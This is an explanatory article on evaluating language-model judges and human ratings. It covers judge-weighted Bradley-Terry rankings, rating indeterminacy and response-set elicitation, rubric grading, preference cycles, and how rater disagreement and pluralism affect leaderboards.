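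P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(γ_k × (r_A − r_B))

A judge with a high γ responds strongly to small differences between models, while one with a γ near zero is almost guessing. If model A's strength is 1 unit above model B's, a judge with a γ of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, and one with a γ of 0.1 only 52%. The fit estimates the strengths and the γ values together, so erratic judges have little influence on the ranking.

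Ordinary rankings pool verdicts as if every judge were equally good. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, this produced intervals that missed the true strengths more often as the data grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate. The judge-aware intervals stayed close to 95% coverage. On real benchmarks, the judge-aware method also brought rankings closer to human preferences.

But γ measures how strongly a judge follows the fitted ranking, and Xu, Tan and colleagues warn against reading it as correctness. The formula lets judges differ in how sharply they distinguish models but assumes that they all rank the models in the same order. If four judges out of five favour long answers, the estimated strengths will partly measure length, and the fifth judge, which ignores length, may get a low γ because it disagrees. Without the added assumption that every γ is positive, a ranking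 and its exact reverse would fit the data equally well.

Like a panel, the method can't detect a bias that all the judges share, so measuring such a bias still requires human verdicts. With 400 of them, the standard error of the measured bias would be about 2.5 points, so a ten-point bias would be easy to detect.

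## When more than one rating is reasonable

Prediction-powered inference and similar corrections treat each human verdict as the one the judge should have given. This assumption is doubtful when the person could just as reasonably have given a different verdict. Suppose a rater has to decide whether the comment "You people never learn" is toxic. It could be a joke among fans of a football team that keeps losing, or an insult aimed at an ethnic group. If the rater sees only the comment, "yes" and "no" are both reasonable, but the form accepts only one.

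Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the existence of more than one reasonable rating "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Their earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two causes: ambiguity, where the rater lacks the context to know what someone meant, and vagueness, where nobody has properly defined the quality being rated. Someone rating advice for a user who is panicking about a presentation can face both, because the rater doesn't know whether the user wants sympathy or a plan, and "helpful" could mean either.

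Indeterminacy can occur within a single rater's mind. Lasting differences between groups of people also spread the ratings, but they are a separate problem.

### Three reasons why ratings vary

If 62 of 100 raters answer "yes", evaluators usually record "yes" as the correct label and mark a judge right or wrong against it. In the first preprint of their study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues separate three things that could lie behind such a split:

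- Raters interpret the item differently. Some find only "yes" reasonable, some only "no", and some both.
- Raters make mistakes, such as misreading the comment.
- Raters who find both answers reasonable have to pick one.

Leaving mistakes aside, they write the result as

O = F·θ

where θ lists the share of raters with each response set, meaning all the ratings a rater considers reasonable. F gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option, and O lists the shares of the final answers.

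Suppose 30% of raters find only "yes" reasonable, 30% only "no" and 40% both, and those who accept both choose "yes" 80% of the time. Then

share answering "yes" = 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.8 = 62%

Now take a model judge with the same views, in the sense that it would give these three response sets equally often over many runs. When it accepts both answers, it chooses "yes" only 10% of the time:

share answering "yes" = 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 34%

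Suppose people and the judge agree that "yes" and "no" are both reasonable answers to an item, but each must choose one. Most people choose "yes", and the judge usually chooses "no". On a test made up of such items, the judge's most common answer would never match the majority label, and the disagreement would come entirely from the forced choice.

Rater mistakes add another matrix, E, so that O = F·E·θ. If one in ten of the raters who find only "no" reasonable misreads the comment and accepts only "yes", three percentage points move from the "no"-only response set to the "yes"-only set, and the share answering "yes" rises from 62% to 65%.

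A forced choice can also make a judge look better than it is. The two judges below come from an example by Guerdan and colleagues, with "yes" and "no" standing for their two options:

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Picks, if both | Answers "yes" | Accepts "yes" | Accepts "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 50% | 10% | "No" | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Judge Z | 0% | 60% | 40% | "Yes" | 40% | 40% | 100% |
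| Judge W | 40% | 50% | 10% | "Yes" | 50% | 50% | 60% |

Judge Z answers "yes" exactly as often as people do, so it looks perfect, but its views are quite different. Judge W shares people's views exactly and looks worse. (The paper puts Judge Z's acceptance of "no" at 60%. All of its response sets contain "no", so the figure should be 100%, which makes the example stronger.)

### Why more forced choices don't help

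If 62% of people answer "yes", at least 62% find "yes" reasonable. The true share could be anything up to 100%, because everyone who answered "no" might have accepted "yes" as well. Collecting many more ratings of the same kind would make the 62% very precise but would not narrow that range. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, without rater error, forced choices reveal the response sets (the answers each rater finds reasonable) only if the form has a separate option for every response set a rater could hold.

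Knowing how people break ties isn't enough to determine which ratings they accept, either. With the 80% rule, 62% "yes" ratings could come from the mixture above or from a population in which 62% accept only "yes", 38% accept only "no" and nobody accepts both.

The missing quantity is the share of people answering "no" who would also have accepted "yes". Calling it β,

share accepting "yes" = share answering "yes" + β × share answering "no"

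In the opening example, 38% of people answered "no", including 8% who accepted both, so β is 8/38, or 21%. For the judge, β is 36/66, or 55%. With these values, the formula gives 70% in both cases, so the difference between the person and the judge disappears.

### Asking for every reasonable answer

In response-set elicitation, the rater picks every option that could reasonably apply, rather than only the best one. The evaluator then counts each option separately, so the shares can add up to more than 100%.

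Here are four ways of comparing the people and the judge from the opening example:

| What the evaluator compares | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Most common forced choice | "Yes" | "No" |
| Shares of forced choices, "yes" / "no" | 62% / 38% | 34% / 66% |
| Options that at least half accept | Both | Both |
| Shares accepting each option, "yes" / "no" | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the last comparison. For each item, they square the difference between the two shares for each option and add the squares. They then average these sums over all items. A score of 0 means the judge and the people find each option reasonable equally often. In their example, Judge W scores 0 and Judge Z scores 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17.

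Someone who runs a website still has to decide whether to hide the comment. Guerdan and colleagues use a threshold, τ, and hide the comment if at least that share of raters accepts "toxic". If 70% accept it, a threshold of 50% hides the comment and one of 75% leaves it up. Choosing τ is a policy decision, and a site for children might set it much lower than a political forum would. With forced choices the site needs a threshold too, but the outcome also depends on whatever made undecided raters lean one way.

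The same arithmetic applies to win rates. If "yes" means that the new model's answer is better, the new model's win rate is 62% according to people and 34% according to the judge. Correcting the judge's figure with human labels would move it to 62%. That would correctly estimate what people choose when they must choose, but the 12 points above 50% come from how they break ties. Guerdan and colleagues argue that indeterminacy also threatens Bradley-Terry rankings and prediction-powered inference, since both depend on human ratings of this kind.

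### The effect on choosing a judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether online comments were toxic, whether news summaries were relevant or fluent, and whether one sentence followed from another. They ranked the judges by several measures of agreement with people, then checked how well the top judge would decide which outputs to hide and estimate how common a property such as toxicity was.

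Judges chosen for forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The figure in the first preprint was 34%, based on five judges and one dataset of online comments. In one comparison from the study's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard method.

A later draft with eight judges shows where the losses come from. The researchers asked each judge about every item ten times in each format to estimate its β. For the fluency of news summaries, the estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. When they answered "not fluent", some judges would rarely have accepted "fluent" as well, while others would have accepted it about half the time.

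On that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first by one measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. On one of the tasks of judging whether one sentence followed from another, the standard method happened to choose the right judge. The loss also depended on how much people's answers left out. Comparing the full spread of forced choices worked nearly as well as comparing response sets until the human raters' β reached about 0.2 or 0.3. Majority labels did worse even when β was small.

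Those judges are now old, but the choice of model still matters most on ambiguous items. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested how well 60 judge designs could tell whether answers were accurate. The designs were right 96.5% of the time on average, and none fell below 92.7%. But on ambiguous items, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be about what the answers meant and others may come from different tie-breaking, but the two can't be separated because the judges were forced to choose.

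### How much the experiments prove

The main weakness of the study by Guerdan and colleagues is that no person in it gave a response set. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated human response sets using values of β across the range they had measured in the judges. Their results show how much a developer could lose if people's tie-breaking fell in that range. If people are much more decisive than the models, the loss will be smaller.

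The comparison of measures also favoured response sets by design. Both tasks, hiding outputs and estimating how common a property is, used the share of people who would accept an option, so a measure that compares those shares ought to do well. The test is fair for a site that wants to hide anything many people could reasonably call toxic, but a company that wants to predict which of two buttons its users will press might do better with forced choices.

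In preference tuning, a response set may discard weak preferences, because a rater can find either verdict reasonable and still like one answer a little more. If raters who accept both verdicts choose the new model's answer 80% of the time, they may have a weak preference for it, or they may equally be following a habit, such as choosing the longer answer when in doubt. To learn more, an evaluator can collect the response set, then ask which way the rater leans, and report the two figures separately.

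The model also assumes that raters with the same response set break ties in the same way. This hardly matters within one group of raters. If half of those who accept both answers always choose "yes" and the other half choose it 60% of the time, the average is still 80% and the result is still 62%. But the assumption can cause errors when a developer measures β in one group and uses it for another. Suppose 40% of a site's users call a comment toxic, and half of the other 60% would also have accepted "toxic". The true share accepting it is 70%. If the developer measured a β of 10% among professional moderators, the formula gives 46%, and the comment would stay up if the threshold for removal were 50%.

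β also differs between items even if everybody breaks ties identically. It was 21% in the opening example. For a comment that 90% of people find clearly harmless and 10% find open to either reading, the same 80% rule gives a β of about 2%. Guerdan and colleagues use a single β for each task when they estimate it from a small sample, and report that this works well. But their simulated raters had the same β on every item within a task, so the experiment couldn't have shown the method failing for this reason.

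Rater mistakes did less damage than forced choices in their simulations. Every judge is compared with the same human ratings, so a rater's error affects all the comparisons and often leaves the order of the judges unchanged. Errors matter more for absolute figures, especially if they lean one way, as they did when crowdworkers trusted assertive answers.

Response sets don't show whether a rater chose two answers because both are reasonable or because the rater didn't know which was right. A rater who hasn't checked a summary against the article may tick both "accurate" and "inaccurate", even though only one is right. Two of the 11 tasks concerned factual consistency, where checking more carefully would often be better than accepting both answers.

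### Cost and advice

Asking a model judge for a response set takes as many calls as asking for one answer, and asking in both formats doubles the number. The repository's guide suggests that response sets may even save human raters effort on simple forms, because a rater who finds both answers reasonable doesn't have to choose between them. Response sets probably take longer when there are many options. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, far too many to estimate from the news summaries' eight ratings per item, so the researchers reduced the scale to two options.

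Hiring enough people to rate each item is the larger expense. Guerdan and colleagues warn that one to three ratings per item usually give too little information about indeterminacy, whichever measure the evaluator uses. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one rating each.

Their advice depends on what the evaluator can still change:

1. Add an option for unclear cases, such as "maybe" or a tie, and tell raters exactly when to use it.
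2. If that isn't possible, collect response sets from people and judges and compare the shares accepting each option.
3. If the forced choices already exist, ask for both formats on a small sample of about 100 ratings and use it to estimate β. The alternative is to try a range of values for β and see whether the best judge changes.
4. If there is nothing but forced choices, compare their full distribution instead of the majority label.

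A sample of 100 people is enough to estimate one β for a whole task, but far too small to estimate a separate β for each kind of item. If 60 of the 100 answer "no" and the true β is 30%, the standard error of the estimated β is about 6 points, which adds about 3.5 points of error to the share accepting "yes".

The advice on comparing distributions is less settled. The draft with eight judges recommends Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on whether the evaluator measures from people to judge or from judge to people. The draft's text and a chart caption in its appendix favour opposite directions. The repository recommends Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that gives the same result both ways.

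For side-by-side comparisons, a clearly defined tie option takes the least work of these remedies. If raters must declare a tie whenever they would accept either verdict, the people and the judge in the opening example both report 30% wins, 40% ties and 30% losses, for a win rate of 50%. In the researchers' simulations, collecting one rating per item on a form with such an option worked as well for selecting judges as collecting three on a form without it. The definition is essential, though, because a rater who thinks that one answer suits a nervous user and the other a calm one may not call them "equally good", and might pick a winner if the form doesn't explain what a tie means.

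### Writing criteria instead

Developers can also try to define the question precisely enough that only one rating is reasonable. In rubric grading, someone first lists criteria for a good answer to a particular request. A person or a model then checks the answer against each criterion, without having to decide what "helpful" means.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, does this for medicine. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations on seven themes, and assesses answers along five dimensions with rubrics that physicians created. A subset of 1,000 harder examples is meant to show the limits of strong models more clearly.

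An invented example shows how rubric grading can work. Someone writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to do. A physician writes three criteria and gives each a number of points. A model reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and replies "met" or "not met". A program adds up the points and divides by the total available. A second physician, just as well qualified, might use the same criteria but weight them differently:

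| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs that need urgent care | Met | Not met | 5 points | 3 points |
| Asks what medicines the person takes | Not met | Met | 3 points | 4 points |
| Explains likely causes in plain words | Not met | Met | 1 point | 3 points |
| **Score for A** | | | 56% | 30% |
| **Score for B** | | | 44% | 70% |

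The rubric lets two graders check the same thing, such as whether the answer lists the warning signs, and they will usually agree. Without it, one might reward caution and the other a thorough explanation, and neither would know what the other had counted. The rubric also gives a model grader medical knowledge it might lack, much as a reference answer helped GPT-4 mark maths.

The people who choose the criteria and points can still disagree about what makes a good answer. Two graders could agree perfectly that A is better under the first physician's rubric and that B is better under the second's. High agreement between graders shows that the rubric is clear, but not whether another expert would have written the same one. Anything the rubric omits has no effect on the score, so an answer that meets all three criteria but also recommends a dangerous dose would score 100% unless the rubric deducts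 points for unsafe advice.

This transfer can be a good thing. A physician can judge better than a crowdworker how much a missing warning sign matters, and a written rubric lets other physicians see that judgment and object to it. They can't do that with a win rate from 500 unexplained clicks. The case for a rubric is weaker when expertise doesn't settle how much each criterion should count. Poets could write detailed criteria for a poem about a goldfish, but readers would have little reason to accept one poet's weights over another's.

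### Criteria can be indeterminate too

Guerdan and colleagues expect more specific rubrics to reduce indeterminacy but not remove it. In the headache example, graders will seldom disagree about whether the answer asked about medicines. But if the answer uses the word "migraine" without defining it, a grader could reasonably decide either way on whether it uses "plain words". The grader must still choose "met" or "not met", so the forced-choice problem remains on a smaller scale.

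Using the same grader for every model doesn't always cancel this out. Suppose model P writes rather vague answers and model Q writes definite ones. A lenient grader marks an unclear criterion as met 80% of the time and a strict one 10% of the time:

| | Clearly met | Clearly not met | Unclear | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 40% | 20% | 40% | 72% | 44% |
| Model Q | 60% | 30% | 10% | 68% | 61% |

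If every criterion is worth the same number of points, P wins with the lenient grader and Q wins easily with the strict one, even though both graders score every clear criterion correctly. A developer who trained a model against the lenient grader would also reward answers vague enough to pass.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, judges had similar overall accuracy, but on some of the harder items, some judges erred only by accepting wrong answers and others only by rejecting right ones. Reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. An evaluator who adopts a rubric should therefore have two different models grade a sample and check which criteria they disagree on. Rewriting will fix some of those criteria. For the rest, the evaluator can allow "unclear" as a third verdict and report its share beside the score.

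Evaluators also have to decide how to combine scores across conversations. According to the survey, the average HealthBench score of leading models doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was still a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. A model that scores 80% on each of four conversations has the same average as one that scores 100% on three and 20% on the fourth. Few physicians would consider the two models equally good if the person in the fourth conversation were having a heart attack.

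Before relying on a rubric score to choose between two models, a developer could have a second group of experts write rubrics for perhaps 50 of the requests without seeing the original rubrics. If the same model wins under both sets, the result doesn't depend on one group's choice of criteria. If the winner changes, better grading won't settle which model to choose, because the experts disagree about what a good answer should contain.

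## When people want different answers

People who understand a request in the same way can still want different answers. One person who has lost a parent may want a religious reply and another a secular one. A win rate measures how many people prefer each reply, but not how much the choice matters to them.

Suppose a new model wins 52% of comparisons. If people also reported how much better or worse its answers were for them, in points on a ten-point scale, the same 52% could come from very different populations:

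| Population | Gain for the 52% who prefer the new model | Loss for the 48% who prefer the old one | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost indifferent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 |
| Strongly divided | 3 | 3 | +0.12 |
| Mild majority, strong minority | 0.5 | 3 | −1.18 |

In the last row, the new model wins the vote but makes people worse off on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that votes don't show whether someone strongly prefers an option or is only breaking a tie. Asking people how strongly they feel helps, although two people with equally strong preferences may give different scores.

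### Preference cycles

With three or more models, there may be no ranking that fits the votes. Here, each of three groups ranks models A, B and C consistently:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Model A beats model B with 65% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 60%. Whichever model a ranking puts first, a majority of voters prefers another one.

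A leaderboard would still show a ranking. According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. If every pair is compared equally often, this is the order of their average win rates, which are 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. B comes first, although 65% of people prefer A to B. If C were removed, A would move into first place even though nobody's preferences had changed.

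In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any ranking method that meets three conditions must copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's. The method must turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, put A above B if everyone does, and order A and B based only on how people rank those two. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) applies this result to preference data. Bradley-Terry breaks the third condition, since removing C can reverse the order of A and B.

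Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and under the assumptions of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the chance of at least one approaches 100%. If many voters each rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is about 9%. Thirty answers contain ten separate sets of three, so the chance rises to at least 60%. Real preferences are less random, because most people agree that some answers are bad, so these figures are probably too high for a leaderboard. The model judge that Xu and colleagues tested on AlpacaEval produced cycles on individual prompts but none between whole models.

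### PRISM: the ranking depends on who rates

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two had to be about the participant's values, and two had to be about something controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening prompt, in about 50 words or fewer. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The website recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number.

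The model rankings changed with who was rating and with the topic. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The GPT models did significantly worse than they did on Chatbot Arena, and Zephyr did significantly better.

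Some of these shifts are noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the first ten models had fairly similar chances of being the collective favourite. The topics also differ between groups, because participants wrote their own prompts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two people in PRISM rated the same item. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by finding clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked. People's preferences still differed within these clusters.

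Kirk and colleagues let random samples of participants each choose the model they rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited everyone else. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a worse model. When 100 white Americans chose, the model suited non-white participants worse than when a representative 100 chose. But it suited the US population as a whole better, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the all-white sample.

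No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one in the American sample had a 45% chance of getting a participant's highest rating among the four answers shown, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Most people could still prefer a model with 45% to each of the others in head-to-head comparisons.

### Answers that nobody offers

Raters can only choose between the answers they see. If a model always gives a secular reply to "I'm struggling with a loss", comparisons between its answers will never show that some people want a religious one.

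In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts. For most prompts, the researchers had prepared one balanced answer and two that leaned towards opposite values: traditional versus secular, or security ("survival") versus self-expression. Participants chose between these and an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. People varied widely within every country, but the English answers of all 21 models tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The models' scores matched only 41% of people's.

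People may vary less than the survey suggests. Each person saw about 14 prompts on these values, or roughly seven for each pair of opposites. If people picked at random among the three prepared answers, their scores on the 0 to 1 scale would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a group with no preferences would also look varied. But noise can't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

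The usual way to collect candidate answers is to send the same prompt several times. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compared this with asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values":

| How the model produced four answers | At least one traditional | At least one survival |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate attempts | 15% | 30% |
| One request for diverse answers | 60% | 53% |

They then tried to train models towards each kind of value. With ordinary candidates, the tuned models' win rates stayed close to 50%, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the diverse candidates, win rates rose to about 70–90%. The same GPT-4o judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so the high win rates partly reflect how GPT-4o interprets each value, but the judge was the same for both sets of candidates.

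The team used the new method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged the same answers for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can study disagreement without the differences in topic that complicate PRISM.

Researchers disagree about how similar models' answers are in general. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that 25 models' metaphors about time mostly described it as either a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, but the rest contained many different images. They also found that 20–32% of answer pairs with different ideas met the original study's threshold for similarity. The original pairs met it two to three times as often,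 so some convergence remains. Like Zhang, Milli and colleagues, they increased variety just by changing the prompt.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. Leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight, raters disagreed about the winner on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and looked for causes. The most common were:

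| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Raters can disagree about a pair for more than one reason, and the researchers agreed only moderately when labeling those reasons, with kappas just under 0.6. Still, most of the reasons are things people can reasonably disagree about. Length control and style control estimate one average effect of length, but some of these raters wanted the longer answer and others the shorter one.

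A model judge hardly notices such splits. The researchers gave one the prompt from Arena-Hard and counted how often it named a winner:

| Human raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagree | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly prefer opposite answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On divided pairs where one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, a judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.94 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A developer that chose to have its model ask would lose points for a policy that many users might prefer.

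Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose that general benchmarks exclude items on which people disagree. This makes sense for measuring basic ability, but developers would learn least about advice and creative writing, where preference tuning matters most. Keeping those items and reporting their results separately avoids this problem.

*Artificial Hivemind* has the most raters per item. Twenty-five people scored each of 750 answers, and 25 compared each of 500 pairs, for 31,250 judgments in total. Reward models and model judges tracked the average human rating less well on answers where people disagreed and on answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to recognise that several answers can be equally good.

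Part of the drop would happen with any judge, however, because answers with similar average ratings leave less real variation to track. The human average is also noisy. When 25 people choose between two equally popular answers, the share who prefer one of them has a standard error of 10 percentage points. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a judge's yes-or-no verdicts were 93% accurate when all five human raters agreed and 80% accurate when only a majority did. The same caution applies to this gap, because a label that two out of five people reject is a less certain standard of accuracy.

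### Separating noise from stable differences

A split vote doesn't prove that people want different things. If everyone has the same 75% chance of preferring answer A, four raters will split 68% of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post.

Asking the same people again can separate the two. Let p be the probability that a given person chooses A on any one occasion. If this varies between people, a person will agree with their own earlier choice more often than with someone else's:

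agreement with oneself − agreement with another person = 2 × variance of p

If everyone has the same p, the difference is zero and all the disagreement is noise. These three populations have the same win rate and the same agreement between people:

| Population | Win rate of A | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 52% of the time | 52% | 50% | 50% |
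| Two camps, each choosing its favourite 85% of the time | 52% | 50% | 75% |
| Two camps that never waver | 52% | 50% | 100% |

Researchers seldom collect the data in the last column. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much" better and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. Only 29 comparisons were in the "slightly" group, so random choices could easily produce that result. To measure stable disagreement, we would also need to know how often two different people agreed on the same pairs.

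Repeat ratings can overstate or understate how consistent people are. People may repeat a choice because they remember making it, or they may change their minds for a good reason after acting on the advice. A consistent preference also isn't necessarily a strong one, because someone can choose the shorter answer every time without caring much about length.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated how consistent each rater was and used this to remove noise from existing datasets. They then compared a program's predictions with every rater's stable opinion instead of the majority label. On a test of detecting toxic comments, the program's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Nearly half of its apparent advantage over guessing depended on ignoring people who consistently disagreed with the majority.

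Without repeat ratings, researchers can look for patterns between groups. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to discard noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement. The model recovered the true labels better than older methods in synthetic data, where the researchers knew them. With real people, a method like this could discard a sincere opinion as noise if others from the same background don't share it.

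### What each measure counts

Once an evaluator knows that a difference is stable, more ratings won't remove it. The evaluator has to choose how to count it, and each common measure makes that choice differently:

| Measure | Whose preferences count | Does intensity count? | What a minority gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One win rate | Everyone in the sample, equally | No | No say if it loses the vote |
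| Results by group | Members of the groups the evaluator names | No | Its own result, if it is one of those groups |
| Predicted share of votes | Everyone in the sample, equally | No | A share that matches its size |
| Coverage of reasonable views | Holders of any view that qualifies | Usually not | A place in the answer |
| Fit to a stated user | The user who gets the answer | If the user mentions it | Answers of its own |
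| A voting rule for rankings | Everyone in the sample | Usually not | A high place for its favourite, if the group is large enough |

### The case for a single score

A developer with one default model has to combine people's preferences by some rule, and a published win rate at least makes that rule visible. People also agree about a lot. In PRISM's survey, factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. People were far more divided about whether a model should reflect their own values, which had an average rating of 54.

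Disagreement about individual answers may also leave a ranking unchanged. In *Whose Gold?*, two pools of raters judged the same items and reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of them, yet both produced the same ranking of six models. Each pool had only two raters per item, so many verdicts depended on the tie-breaking rule, but four of the five rules tested gave identical rankings.

This works when the models differ enough in quality, but *Whose Gold?* also estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time. A single score can therefore rule out a clearly worse model, but it is less reliable for choosing between two versions that appeal to different people. In that case, an evaluator can at least report how many people strongly preferred each version.

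### Results by group

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) compared Arena's overall ranking with 388 rankings for smaller groups of votes. Rankings for a single language or language family predicted votes in that group much better than the overall ranking did. Rankings by task were no better than the overall one.

This is useful to anyone choosing a model for Polish speakers, but it doesn't show that Polish speakers want something different. They may want the same clear, correct answers as everyone else and vote against models that write poor Polish. Small groups also give imprecise results. A group that casts 5% of the votes will have a confidence interval about 4.5 times as wide as the overall one.

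Jung and colleagues warn that pooled rankings may reflect the values of the most active or dominant voters. Reporting results separately for each group can reveal this, but someone must choose the groups. In the survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, people within each country differed widely, so a national average could hide minority views, as a global average can.

### Predicting how people will vote

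A judge can predict the share of people who would prefer each answer instead of naming a winner. If 60% of people prefer answer A, a judge that predicts 58% and one that predicts 95% both pick the right winner, but their squared errors are 0.0004 and 0.1225.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of ratings instead of one number. They tested how often a model could tell a pair of responses that raters strongly disagreed on from another pair; guessing would score 50%. Ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models scored 46% on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. The best new models scored 62% and 65%, so they can help find such pairs but will miss many.

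A perfect prediction of people's votes would include their mistakes. If crowdworkers trust assertive answers, an accurate judge will predict votes for those answers. The problem is more serious when a model's own answers have to match public opinion, which *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls distributional pluralism. On a question of fact, such a model would give a popular false answer as often as people believe it.

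### Covering the reasonable views

One answer to a controversial question can present several views. The *Roadmap* calls this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured it with 1,208 people representative of the United States, 60 questions and eight models. Participants rated how well each answer represented their own view. The researchers grouped people with similar ratings and counted a group as covered if its rating reached a threshold of 4:

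score = groups covered / all groups

If four groups hold different views on a question and an answer satisfies two of them, it scores 0.5. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. An automated version of the scoring ranked models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.88, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not recommend it as a replacement for human ratings.

This score gives a view held by 5% of people as much weight as one held by 60%. That protects minority views, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that if evaluators disagree about this too, reducing their judgments to one score brings back the original problem. It recommends keeping each evaluator's verdict.

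A cautious answer may not score well on coverage. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderately negative correlation between coverage and political neutrality, perhaps because people don't see their own view in a bland summary. Coverage is also the wrong goal for some requests, since someone who asks for a poem probably wants only one. Jung and colleagues found no consistent agreement on whether people prefer balanced answers or ones that take a position.

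### Adapting to a stated user

A model could instead give each person the kind of answer they say they want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that fits a particular user's needs. The reward models were right 70–75% of the time without any information about the user, because a clear and constructive answer suits most people. A judge that sees the user's profile and scores 75% may therefore be making no use of it.

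An evaluator can check whether a judge adapts to a person's profile by running the test with and without the profile, or by swapping in the profile of someone who wants the opposite. If the verdict stays the same, the judge isn't adapting. Adding the raw profile to the prompt did not bring the expected gain, so getting a judge to adapt is harder than it sounds.

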